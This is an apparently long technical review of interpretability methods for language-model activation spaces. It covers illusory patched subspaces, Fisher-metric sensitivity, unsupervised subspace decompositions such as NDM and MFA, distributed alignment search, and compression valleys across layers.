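| Only its unreadable part | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, "unreadable" means the output matrix sends that part to zero. In the residual stream, it means three of the heads that pick the name cannot read it, although other heads can.

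Patching the learned MLP direction has a large effect, yet patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction's two parts have similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, but neither has much effect alone. The unreadable part distinguishes the two name orders well, and patching turns that difference into a change along the readable part. In the residual stream, by contrast, the readable part alone has nearly the full effect.

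Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts. The effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2 XL, where patching a learned direction could change the city that the model gives for a landmark. Removing the unreadable part of the direction eliminated the effect.

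### Is it an illusion?

One reply is that the direction may be real. In the small network, the activations along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and the perpendicular direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ both vary with the input, and they contribute $x$ and $-x$ to the output. So we could equally well say that the network has two working pathways that cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that whether the direction counts as illusory depends on which coordinates we treat as meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues also dispute the original interpretation and argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

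For the MLP, Makelov and colleagues have the better argument. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction that worked when patched, and its effect was even stronger. Since a patch can succeed without depending on what the MLP has learned, its success can't be evidence of that learning. They also argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained real signals that happened to cancel.

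*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a broader term for this problem, "hidden pathway", which means a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour under an intervention. One simple check is to compare the patched activations with natural ones. In the small network, every natural hidden vector has a second value of zero, so (4, 1, 3) is unnatural. But some unnatural activations are harmless, and the same paper distinguishes these from the ones that undermine a claim about the mechanism.

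Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting the direction and patching only its readable part, as in the table. They also recommend searching in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP, because every update to a token position passes through the stream. The split is harder there because, after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, every direction is readable by at least one later component. The test therefore requires some knowledge of which heads matter.

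Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Their argument uses a linear approximation. If $g$ is the gradient of the output score and $\Delta = x_s - x_b$, then patching a subspace changes the score by about $g^\top UU^\top\Delta$, and patching everything perpendicular to it changes the score by about $g^\top(I-UU^\top)\Delta$. These add up to the effect of the whole patch, $g^\top\Delta$, so the subspace can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the perpendicular part changes the score in the opposite direction. With $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$, for example, the whole patch has an effect of 1, but the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.21 and the perpendicular direction −0.21. Training a subspace for a large effect favours such directions, so learned subspaces often score higher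 than the whole activation.

Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation on its own, and the effect that it adds to a patch at one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this one, with an error range, and don't count any excess as extra evidence about the place.
3. If the whole patch has no clear effect, don't interpret the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

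They also recommend repeating the patch while holding the later attention patterns fixed, to find out how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

This check would flag the MLP direction, where patching the direction alone has an effect of 47% and the whole patch has an effect of −8%. It would also flag the residual-stream direction, at 141% against 124%, even though that direction passed the other tests. It would miss the illusion in the small network, where the misleading patch and the whole patch both change the output from 3 to 5. Comparing with the whole patch therefore shows whether an effect is too large, but the split is still needed to find out where the effect comes from.

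### Measuring directions by their effect on the output

Interventions test one chosen subspace at a time. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how sensitive the output is to every direction at once. It uses Fisher information, the rate at which a probability distribution changes as its inputs change.

Take an activation at some layer and add a small vector $\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final-layer vector with respect to this activation, so the final vector changes by about $J\delta$. Let $H$ be the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives to their tokens. The change in the next-token distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is then

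$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top HJ.$$

$G$ is called the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of distance between output distributions back to an earlier layer. A small step along an eigenvector of $G$ with a large eigenvalue changes the prediction a lot. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that a step in a direction the Jacobian sends to zero has no first-order effect on the output.

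When only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and unembedding vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the matrix $H$ equals $p(1-p)(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top$. A change therefore matters only if it favours one token over the other, and it matters about 25 times as much when the tokens are equally likely ($p=0.5$) as when one is almost certain ($p=0.99$). With $n$ plausible tokens, at most $n-1$ directions matter, which is one reason to expect few sensitive directions.

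Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, in 100 contexts per layer. The effective rank below uses the same entropy formula as the covariance effective rank, but with the eigenvalues of $G$.

| Layer | Median effective rank | Middle half of contexts | Median as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 14–25 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 29 | 21–42 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 117 | 39–152 | 15.2% |
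| 11 | 131 | 52–154 | 17.1% |

In GPT-2 Small, the prediction is sensitive to fewer directions at early layers than at late ones. If $A$ is the matrix of derivatives from one layer to the next and $G$ is the later layer's matrix, then the earlier layer's matrix is $A^\top GA$. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these distortions can build up over the network. They don't have to, so the pattern may not hold for every model. Calculating $G$ exactly for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B would have taken too much compute, so Wang and colleagues used an approximation that keeps 50 directions. The resulting effective ranks, about 3 to 6, aren't comparable with the exact values.

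There is some evidence that this geometry matters in practice. Wang and colleagues added vectors to the activations to steer the models from one verb form to another, such as "run" to "runs". They compared steps chosen using $G$ with steps chosen by weighting all directions equally. For the same change in verb form on GPT-2 Small, the equally weighted steps disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more in 80% of cases, by a median factor of 1.3.

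Layer 3 may use more than 18 dimensions overall, because each $G$ describes only one context and different contexts may depend on different directions. This is likely, since the leading gradient directions from one set of texts captured only 5–7% of the gradients from another in the split-half test described earlier. $G$ also describes only the next token's distribution. It excludes information that an activation supplies to later tokens through attention, so its rank may understate the number of directions in use, especially at early layers.

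A sensitive direction may also be dormant, because $G$ takes no account of how much the activations actually vary. Removing a unit direction $v$ moves an activation by $v^\top(x-\mu)$ along it, so the expected change in the prediction is roughly

$$\tfrac12 \times (\text{variance along } v)\times(v^\top Gv),$$

provided that the sensitivity $v^\top Gv$ is about the same for all inputs. A disconnected direction scores zero because its sensitivity is zero, and a dormant one because its variance is. This is a cheap way to choose which directions to test, but the approximation holds only for small steps. For a direction with very large variance, it is safer to remove it and run the model.

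## Splitting activation space into subspaces

In the examples so far, someone chose or trained the subspace to intervene on for a particular purpose. An alternative is to divide all of activation space into subspaces and then work out what each one holds. Ideally, each subspace would behave like a variable in a computer program, keeping the same role for every input while its value changed. One might hold the previous token and another the position in the text.

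The obvious way to divide the space, sorting the principal components by variance and cutting the list into blocks, can split one kind of information across several blocks. There is no reason to expect each kind to occupy a single band of variance. If the previous token affects one high-variance direction and twenty low-variance ones, information about it will end up in several blocks, mixed with parts of other kinds of information.

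Principal components are also only uncorrelated, which is weaker than being independent. Suppose two independent coordinates are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the points fill a square. The variance is the same in every direction, so the covariance gives no reason to choose the directions of the sides over those of the diagonals. But each diagonal mixes the two variables, and positions along the two diagonals are not independent, because a point at the far end of one must be at the middle of the other.

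### Minimising the distance to the nearest neighbour

Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) uses the shape of the activation cloud to choose between such axes. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from groups of mutually exclusive features. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under", so at most one previous-token feature is active at a time. Features from different groups, such as the previous token and the topic, can occur together. Superposition causes little interference among features that never occur together, so a network can limit interference by letting features overlap within a group while keeping different groups at right angles.

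Suppose one group has three features in a horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of at most one feature from each group. Seen from above, the points fall on three lines, so each has a close neighbour. Projected onto a vertical plane instead, the combinations of the two groups cover an area, and neighbours are farther apart. NDM looks for the view in which neighbours are close:

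1. Multiply every activation $h_n$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the space.
2. Cut the new coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
3. Find each activation's nearest neighbour within each block, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the total distance,

$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\hat h_n^{(s)}-\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big\|,$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is block $s$ of the rotated activation and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block.

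4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions, merge pairs above a threshold, and continue training until no pair exceeds it.

Projecting $N$ points in the square onto a side spreads them over a length of 2, while projecting them onto a diagonal spreads them over 2.83. The average gap to the nearest neighbour is therefore about 41% larger on the diagonals, so minimising this gap selects the sides.

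There is also a justification that doesn't require feature groups. The average logarithm of the neighbour distance is, up to a constant, an estimate of entropy $H$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The dependence among the blocks is their total correlation,

$$C = \sum_s H(X_s) - H(X_1,\dots,X_S).$$

Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole cloud, so reducing the entropy of the separate blocks makes them less dependent. In the square, the total correlation is 0 along the sides and 0.31 nats along the diagonals. The link to NDM is only approximate, because NDM's objective uses the distance itself instead of its logarithm. Huang and Hahn report that adding the logarithm didn't help. The method also needs a non-Gaussian cloud, because every rotation of a round Gaussian cloud gives independent coordinates and equal neighbour distances.

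Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features form two groups of 20, and each group has one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise. The trained network placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces. NDM received only the activations, started with six blocks of two dimensions, and merged them into two blocks of six dimensions. Each block depended almost entirely on one group.

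With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 in 64, the partitions were close but imperfect, mainly because training got stuck before reaching the best rotation. These tests favour NDM because the data fit its assumptions. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the toy network no longer kept the groups fully perpendicular, so the assumption that they are perpendicular may be less accurate for kinds of information that are usually absent.

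### Does each subspace hold one thing?

The true groups are unknown in a language model, so Huang and Hahn used GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had traced how the model does two tasks. One is the names task from the previous section. The other uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. In each of five tests, they changed one piece of information in the prompt, then patched one subspace at a time and measured the effect on the answer. In a good partition, almost all of the effect comes from patching one subspace.

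They measure this with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If patching subspace $i$ has effect $\Delta_i$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\Delta_i-\Delta_j|}{2S\sum_i\Delta_i}.$$

The coefficient is 0 when all $S$ subspaces have the same effect and $1-1/S$ when one subspace accounts for the whole effect. In the year test, one of NDM's 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a valid answer by 0.297, the next by 0.054, and the others by at most 0.019, which gives a coefficient of 0.72. After inspecting several lists of effects like this one, Huang and Hahn chose 0.6 as the threshold for a satisfactory partition.

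A subspace can get a high score just because it is large. At layer 4, where the NDM blocks have between 32 and 128 dimensions, effects proportional to dimension would give a coefficient of 0.28. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute the coefficient with each effect divided by the subspace's dimension, and again with each effect divided by the subspace's variance. The table shows the average of the three versions.

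| Partition | Previous token | Name position, layer 6 | Name position, layer 8 | Repeated name | Year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Principal components, strongest in the smallest blocks | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Principal components, strongest in the largest blocks | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
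| Random rotation | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Leaving the original coordinates unrotated also gives an average of 0.21. For the SAE baseline, Huang and Hahn grouped features with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They then assigned each group the main directions of its reconstructions that they hadn't already assigned to earlier groups.

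The evidence that NDM beats blocks of principal components is strong. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the best one on these same five tests, so 0.71 is probably optimistic, but even the worst combination scored 0.52. The evidence that NDM beats SAE clusters is weaker. The clusters' score of 0.56, also the best of many settings, is higher than NDM's worst. Without the corrections for dimension and variance, the clusters win two of the five tests, by 0.73 to 0.63 for the name position at layer 8 and by 0.74 to 0.50 for the repeated name.

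The score also depends on which text the activations come from. The best settings scored 0.71 with MiniPile, a varied collection, but only 0.61 with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data.

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took an activation, searched about 1.2 million others for those most similar to it within that subspace, and looked for what the matching texts had in common. At layer 4, they identified a 64-dimensional subspace for the previous token, another for repetition, and 32-dimensional ones for position and topic. Patching experiments support the previous-token label. In the previous-token test, patching that subspace lowered the logit difference by 3.60, and the next largest effect was 0.03.

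Of the remaining subspaces, five hold slightly different information about the last few tokens and together take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Two others have no clear interpretation. In one of those two, nearly all activations point the same way, and their length is about 2,000 at the end-of-sequence token and 10 to 50 in other examples. This looks like a massive activation that has its own subspace.

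Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to two larger models, using prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks for his field, so the model can either copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person made the model copy every time. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted copying had no effect. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern.

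That suggests separate routes for recalled and copied knowledge, and the simpler partitions typically failed to separate them. But Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace could hold a supporting fact, such as whether the name has appeared before, rather than the knowledge itself.

### Regions with their own subspaces

NDM uses the same blocks for every input. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the activations into regions and give each region its own subspace. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s. An activation in region $k$ has the form

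$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ is a matrix with a few columns called loadings, $z$ holds coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\epsilon$ is noise with a diagonal covariance $\Psi$. Each region is then a Gaussian cloud with covariance $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$, stretched mainly along the subspace that the loadings span. Because $\Psi$ is diagonal, the fit can depend on the choice of axes, a drawback in the residual stream, where no axes are special in theory.

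To decompose an activation, we compute the probability that it belongs to each region and then estimate its coordinates there:

$$\hat z_k = (I+W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

Suppose a region in a two-dimensional activation space has centre (10, 0), a single loading (0, 2) and noise variance 1 in each coordinate. For the activation (10.5, 3), the formula gives $\hat z = (2\times3)/(1+2^2) = 1.2$. The model therefore describes the activation as the centre plus an offset of (0, 2.4), and treats the remaining (0.5, 0.6) as noise. If several regions are plausible, the reconstruction averages their descriptions, weighted by their probabilities.

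The loadings aren't unique. For any rotation $Q$ of the coordinates $z$, $(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^\top = W_kW_k^\top$, so the rotated loadings fit the data equally well. Another training run could find the same subspace with completely different loadings, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the whole subspace rather than its individual axes. They give examples of single loadings, such as one that promotes "detective" and "spy" in a region about film genres, but acknowledge that a loading doesn't define a unique direction of meaning.

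They trained 12 mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers of each model, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Every region had ten loadings (rank 10). Each mixture used 100 million activations, which is roughly 3,000 per region for the largest mixtures. They set the initial centres by running k-means clustering on 4 million activations, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, loadings, noise and region weights jointly to maximise the likelihood of the observed activations.

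Some regions are narrow and cover one word, such as "National", in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad. One theme can also span several regions, so the number of regions is not a count of concepts. In a sample of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, a language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

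In Shafran and colleagues' results, the 32,000-region mixture had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE at two of the four layers, 0.004 against 0.023 at layer 8 of Llama and 4.48 against 4.60 at layer 18 of Gemma. This contradicts their statement that SAEs reconstruct the activations more accurately in every setting. Using only the nearest K-means centre raised the error by 30–50%, so the subspaces contribute a good deal to the mixture's accuracy.

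*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute and divides activation space into regions rather than subspaces. An activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it lies within a set distance of that example. Otherwise, it is stored as a new example.

### Finding and steering concepts

Shafran and colleagues tested whether their regions and loadings can locate information that the model uses. In one benchmark, an intervention must change a single fact about a city (its continent, country or language). In the other, it must change which position the model picks in a multiple-choice question. The table gives scores as percentages, and the rows for city facts average the three attributes.

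| Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | Supervised mask | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts, Gemma-2-2B | 59.7 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| City facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 61.7 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task and came close to distributed alignment search on city facts. It scored slightly higher than distributed alignment search on continents, by 85.7% to 84.2% in Gemma and 81.6% to 81.1% in Llama. On multiple choice, it scored far below distributed alignment search, and in Llama it also scored below PCA.

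For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained smaller mixtures than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions. They used the benchmark's own training texts, which could give MFA an advantage over SAEs trained on general text. The test also isn't fully unsupervised, because labelled examples determine which parts of the decomposition to swap.

A single factor analyser, with one centre and one subspace, did as well as the mixture on city facts, so these results are no evidence that the city task needs separate regions. But on multiple choice, the single analyser scored only about 35% in both models. Using only the centres cut Gemma's score on that task from 80% to 39%, so multiple choice seems to need both the regions and their subspaces.

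For steering, they moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre,

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k,$$

and asked a language model to judge whether the resulting text was fluent and expressed the region's theme. The combined score was roughly twice that of SAE features in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, with layer 8 of Llama as an exception. MFA also usually beat a supervised method that adds the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. It lost to two other supervised approaches, a trained steering direction and simply telling the model which concept to discuss.

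The comparison with SAEs is not fully direct because the methods steered towards different concepts. A theme such as films may be easier to recognise in a short text than an SAE feature's more specific concept. MFA's advantage came from its higher concept score, and its text was slightly less fluent on average. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of the average MFA decomposition by length, compared with 29% for SAEs, but they used different criteria for the two methods. People judged the offset within a region by whether similar activations shared a concept, whereas an SAE feature counted as interpretable only if its existing description matched the context.

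### Starting from a hypothesis

With labels or a theory of the computation, we can search for a particular subspace directly. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used to find their misleading direction, starts from a causal model, a small program whose intermediate variables the network might also compute. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and illustrated it with a network that computes "p and q".

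The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the pair (p, q) by 20° to get two hidden values, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). Copying the first hidden value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If that value stood for p, the output should have changed to "true". Rotating the hidden space back by 20° makes its coordinates equal to p and q, and copying the first coordinate then changes the output to "true".

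DAS uses gradient descent to find such a rotation in a larger network. It swaps part of the rotated vector between two inputs, compares the network's answer with the causal model's prediction, and adjusts the rotation to make them agree. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the rotated space also includes a leftover subspace for activity irrelevant to the variables. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree.

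The original method requires choosing the size of each subspace in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which learns the size with a mask over the rotated coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In one, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (equal or unequal). It had subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", which couldn't be broken down into representations of the individual objects. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved as if it held the relation between the two words, for example that "dog" implies "mammal", but it actually held the identities of the two words. So even perfect accuracy doesn't establish that a subspace holds the variable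 in the form the researcher proposed.

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) tests a hypothesis about shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, give each input a numerical label $y_i$ and choose the distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ that two labels would have on the proposed shape. They then look for a linear projection $W$ that reproduces these distances, by minimising

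$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2.$$

Dates can be scaled from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. Mid-December (0.96) and mid-January (0.04) are then 0.92 apart on a line, but $2\sin(0.08\pi)=0.50$ apart on a circle of radius 1. The stress score compares the projected and proposed distances on inputs that weren't used to fit $W$. A lower score means a better fit.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, circles and clusters, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A circle usually fitted best for prompts about the order of dates, but clusters fitted best at the end of prompts about who was born in a given season. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, though Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the logarithmic spacing of their examples.

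Adding noise to the subspace that SMDS found for dates lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but weaker evidence that it uses the circular shape.

SMDS can only rank the shapes the researcher supplies, and their scores are often close. Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data 500 times to separate the best shapes. The fits were much worse with shuffled labels, so the method doesn't simply find whatever shape the researcher supplies.

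### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Assumes | Needs | Returns | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | Different kinds of information occupy perpendicular subspaces, the same for all inputs | Activations, and hours of GPU time per layer | A division of the whole space into blocks | The subspaces overlap, or the kinds of information are strongly dependent |
| MFA | Activations form regions that are roughly Gaussian and low-dimensional | Many activations, and a choice of rank and number of regions | A centre and a subspace for each region | An activation lies outside the regions in the training data |
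| DAS | The network implements the proposed causal model | A causal model and pairs of inputs | A subspace for each variable, with an accuracy | The causal model is wrong, or patching works through a dormant pathway |
| SMDS | A linear projection reveals the proposed shape | Numerical labels and candidate shapes | A small subspace and a stress score | The right shape isn't among the candidates, or several fit equally well |

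NDM is better suited to features that vary independently. If any of 1,000 previous tokens can occur with any of 1,000 topics, NDM can represent both with two blocks, whereas a mixture like MFA would need up to a million regions to give each combination its own. MFA works better for distinctions that exist only in some contexts. For instance, it can give film genre a subspace within the region for films without using dimensions in other regions.

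Neither unsupervised method is a good choice for separating facts that depend on each other. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so country and continent have high mutual information. Huang and Hahn expected that NDM might merge them for this reason. DAS can search for a separate subspace for each, because its causal model can change one without the other.

A hybrid approach, used in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), keeps the SAE's large dictionary but replaces its single directions with groups of directions that activate together. One group can then represent a feature with several dimensions.

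## What the measurements show across layers and training

Eigenvalue summaries need little enough computation to run at every layer and every saved checkpoint of a model, though they can't divide activation space or identify what it holds. The results are curves of dimension against depth, training step, layer width or batch size. Most of these curves are only observations, but in a few cases researchers changed the model to test what causes a curve or whether the dimension matters.

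### The valley in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how evenly variance is spread across directions at each layer of several language models. They computed an entropy from each prompt's token vectors, which is the logarithm of the covariance effective rank except that the vectors are not centred. In autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones, this entropy drops in the middle layers and then recovers. Skean and colleagues call this a compression valley. The entropy changes much less with depth in BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

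The valley has been attributed to the training objective, partly because image transformers trained autoregressively have one too. The comparison with BERT can't establish this, because BERT differs in its attention as well as its objective. Its first token receives information from the other tokens, which never happens in an autoregressive transformer.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six transformers on 7,500 school maths problems and found that layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's activation vector had a correlation of about −0.9 with changes in entropy. In Pythia-410M, entropy always dropped at layer 5, whatever the prompt. As described earlier, removing one MLP's output at the first token largely prevented the valley in Llama 3 8B. In models that build up their massive activations in several stages, blocking one stage weakened the valley and blocking all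 of them eliminated it. These interventions establish that massive activations at the first token cause the valley in these transformers. Skean and colleagues also report pronounced changes in the middle layers of Mamba, a language model without attention layers, but these experiments didn't include it.

The middle layers can still represent texts well despite the entropy valley. Skean and colleagues tested each layer's output on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. This result is easier to explain if one token causes the low entropy than if the middle layers have discarded most of the information. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the first token's vector becomes nearly the same for every input. Such a vector shifts the average vectors of texts of the same length by a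 similar amount, so it hardly affects the differences between them.

When entropy recovers after a dip, it doesn't always peak at the last layer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a high-low-high profile in two instruction-tuned models, with peaks around layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. These results are observational and don't involve an intervention on either model.

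### A bottleneck across token positions

Eliasof describes a similar dip using a table of token positions. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, let $H$ be the $T\times d$ activation matrix and $\tilde H$ the same matrix after subtracting the average token vector. The token covariance map is

$$C = \frac1d\,\tilde H\tilde H^\top.$$

The map's entry for two positions is large and positive if their vectors differ from the average in the same direction. Because the map keeps positions separate, it can show how closely the answer options in a multiple-choice prompt are related to each other and to the question. Its effective rank is the same as that of the prompt's ordinary covariance matrix, because the nonzero eigenvalues of the two matrices differ only by a constant factor.

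Eliasof computed the map for 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, for a total of 19,880 pairs of prompt and model. Effective rank reached its minimum between the first and last layers in 99.97% of cases. Eliasof interprets this as the model first compressing the prompt and then comparing the answers. Replacing the options with placeholders reduced the late links between them but left the compression in place, which gives some support for the later stage.

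The compression looks a lot like the effect of massive activations at the first token. In Qwen2.5-7B, effective rank reaches its minimum only about 11% of the way through the network, where massive activations tend to appear. At the minimum, the MLP lowers effective rank while attention raises it, and massive activations come from MLPs. Rewording the prompt or replacing the correct answer leaves the minimum at the same layer, and telling the model to inspect the options rather than choose one barely moves it.

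Eliasof repeated the analysis with every centred vector scaled to length 1, and still found an interior minimum in 91% of cases. This does not rule out the first token as the cause, because the centring comes before the scaling. In the earlier example of 256 tokens, the first vector has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1, so the average vector has length 3.9 and points along the first token. If the other vectors start out perpendicular to the first, subtracting the average gives each of them a component of −3.9 along it, which makes up about 94% of their squared length. Scaling them to length 1 doesn't change that share. Dropping the first token, or scaling before centring, would be a better test.

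Eliasof projected the activations near the minimum onto the leading quarter of the map's eigenvectors in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 10.5). Accuracy therefore depends on some of what the projection removes. But in a sweep over layers, the greatest disruption of the late comparison structure occurred within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings, so Eliasof claims only that the surrounding region matters.

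The projection removes the prompt's average token vector, which can be large, as well as the weak directions. The rows of $\tilde H$ add up to zero, so every eigenvector of $C$ with a nonzero eigenvalue is perpendicular to the vector of all ones. Projecting the uncentred $H$ onto these eigenvectors therefore deletes this average, which may cause part of the lost accuracy.

A more precise experiment shows that the bottleneck retains some information about the individual options. Eliasof replaced one answer with another of the same token length and copied only the replacement's activations into the original run at the bottleneck. The replacement became the model's preferred answer in about one example in ten.

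### Making every layer readable

These experiments damage a model that has already learned to use a certain number of dimensions. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) instead trained models under different constraints and compared the dimensions they learned to use. The models have the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text.

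In the ordinary versions, the middle layers write mostly at right angles to the directions that the unembedding reads. The participation ratio drops to about 10 in the middle of the network and rises to 70 or more at the last layer. To make every layer readable, Oskin passed each layer's residual stream through the final normalisation and the unembedding. This gives a vector of token scores $z^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$, which should point the same way as the final scores $z$. The training penalty, with both vectors centred over the vocabulary, is

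$$\frac{\beta}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\cos\angle(z^{(\ell)},z)-1\right)^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the strength.

Other models had the opposite constraint on their first half, which had to stay at right angles to the output directions while the second half lined up with them. A fixed rotation between the halves made this arrangement easier to learn. The rotation can be sparse, mixing coordinates in pairs, or dense, mixing all of them. The table averages the usable runs. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Lower perplexity means better prediction of ordinary text.

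| Training | Usable runs | Participation ratio, layers 0–6 | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | about 25 | 26.6% | 19.2 |
| Every layer readable | 6 of 15 | 14 (range 9–21) | 25.8% | 19.5 |
| Two halves, sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 30 (range 17–56) | 26.0% | 19.2 |
| Two halves, dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 54 (range 42–64) | 25.7% | 19.3 |

Making every layer readable cut the participation ratio almost in half, but the average scores stayed within the range of the ordinary runs, and scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, were about the same. The dense rotation doubled the ratio and did not improve the scores. The participation ratio therefore had no visible effect on these benchmarks between about 14 and 54. This is better evidence than a correlation because Oskin changed the training on purpose, although each constraint also changed other things about the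 models.

The participation ratio can fall without the model losing any directions. Suppose 25 directions have equal variance, so the ratio is 25. Multiplying the variance of one of them by 6.5 lowers the ratio to 14, even though the other 24 are unchanged. Something like this is plausible here, because the penalty encourages large components along the output directions. In the readable models, the MLPs added 9,103 on average to the score of the predicted token and attention subtracted 8,113. In the ordinary models, the MLPs added only 255. The benchmarks did not detect this difference either.

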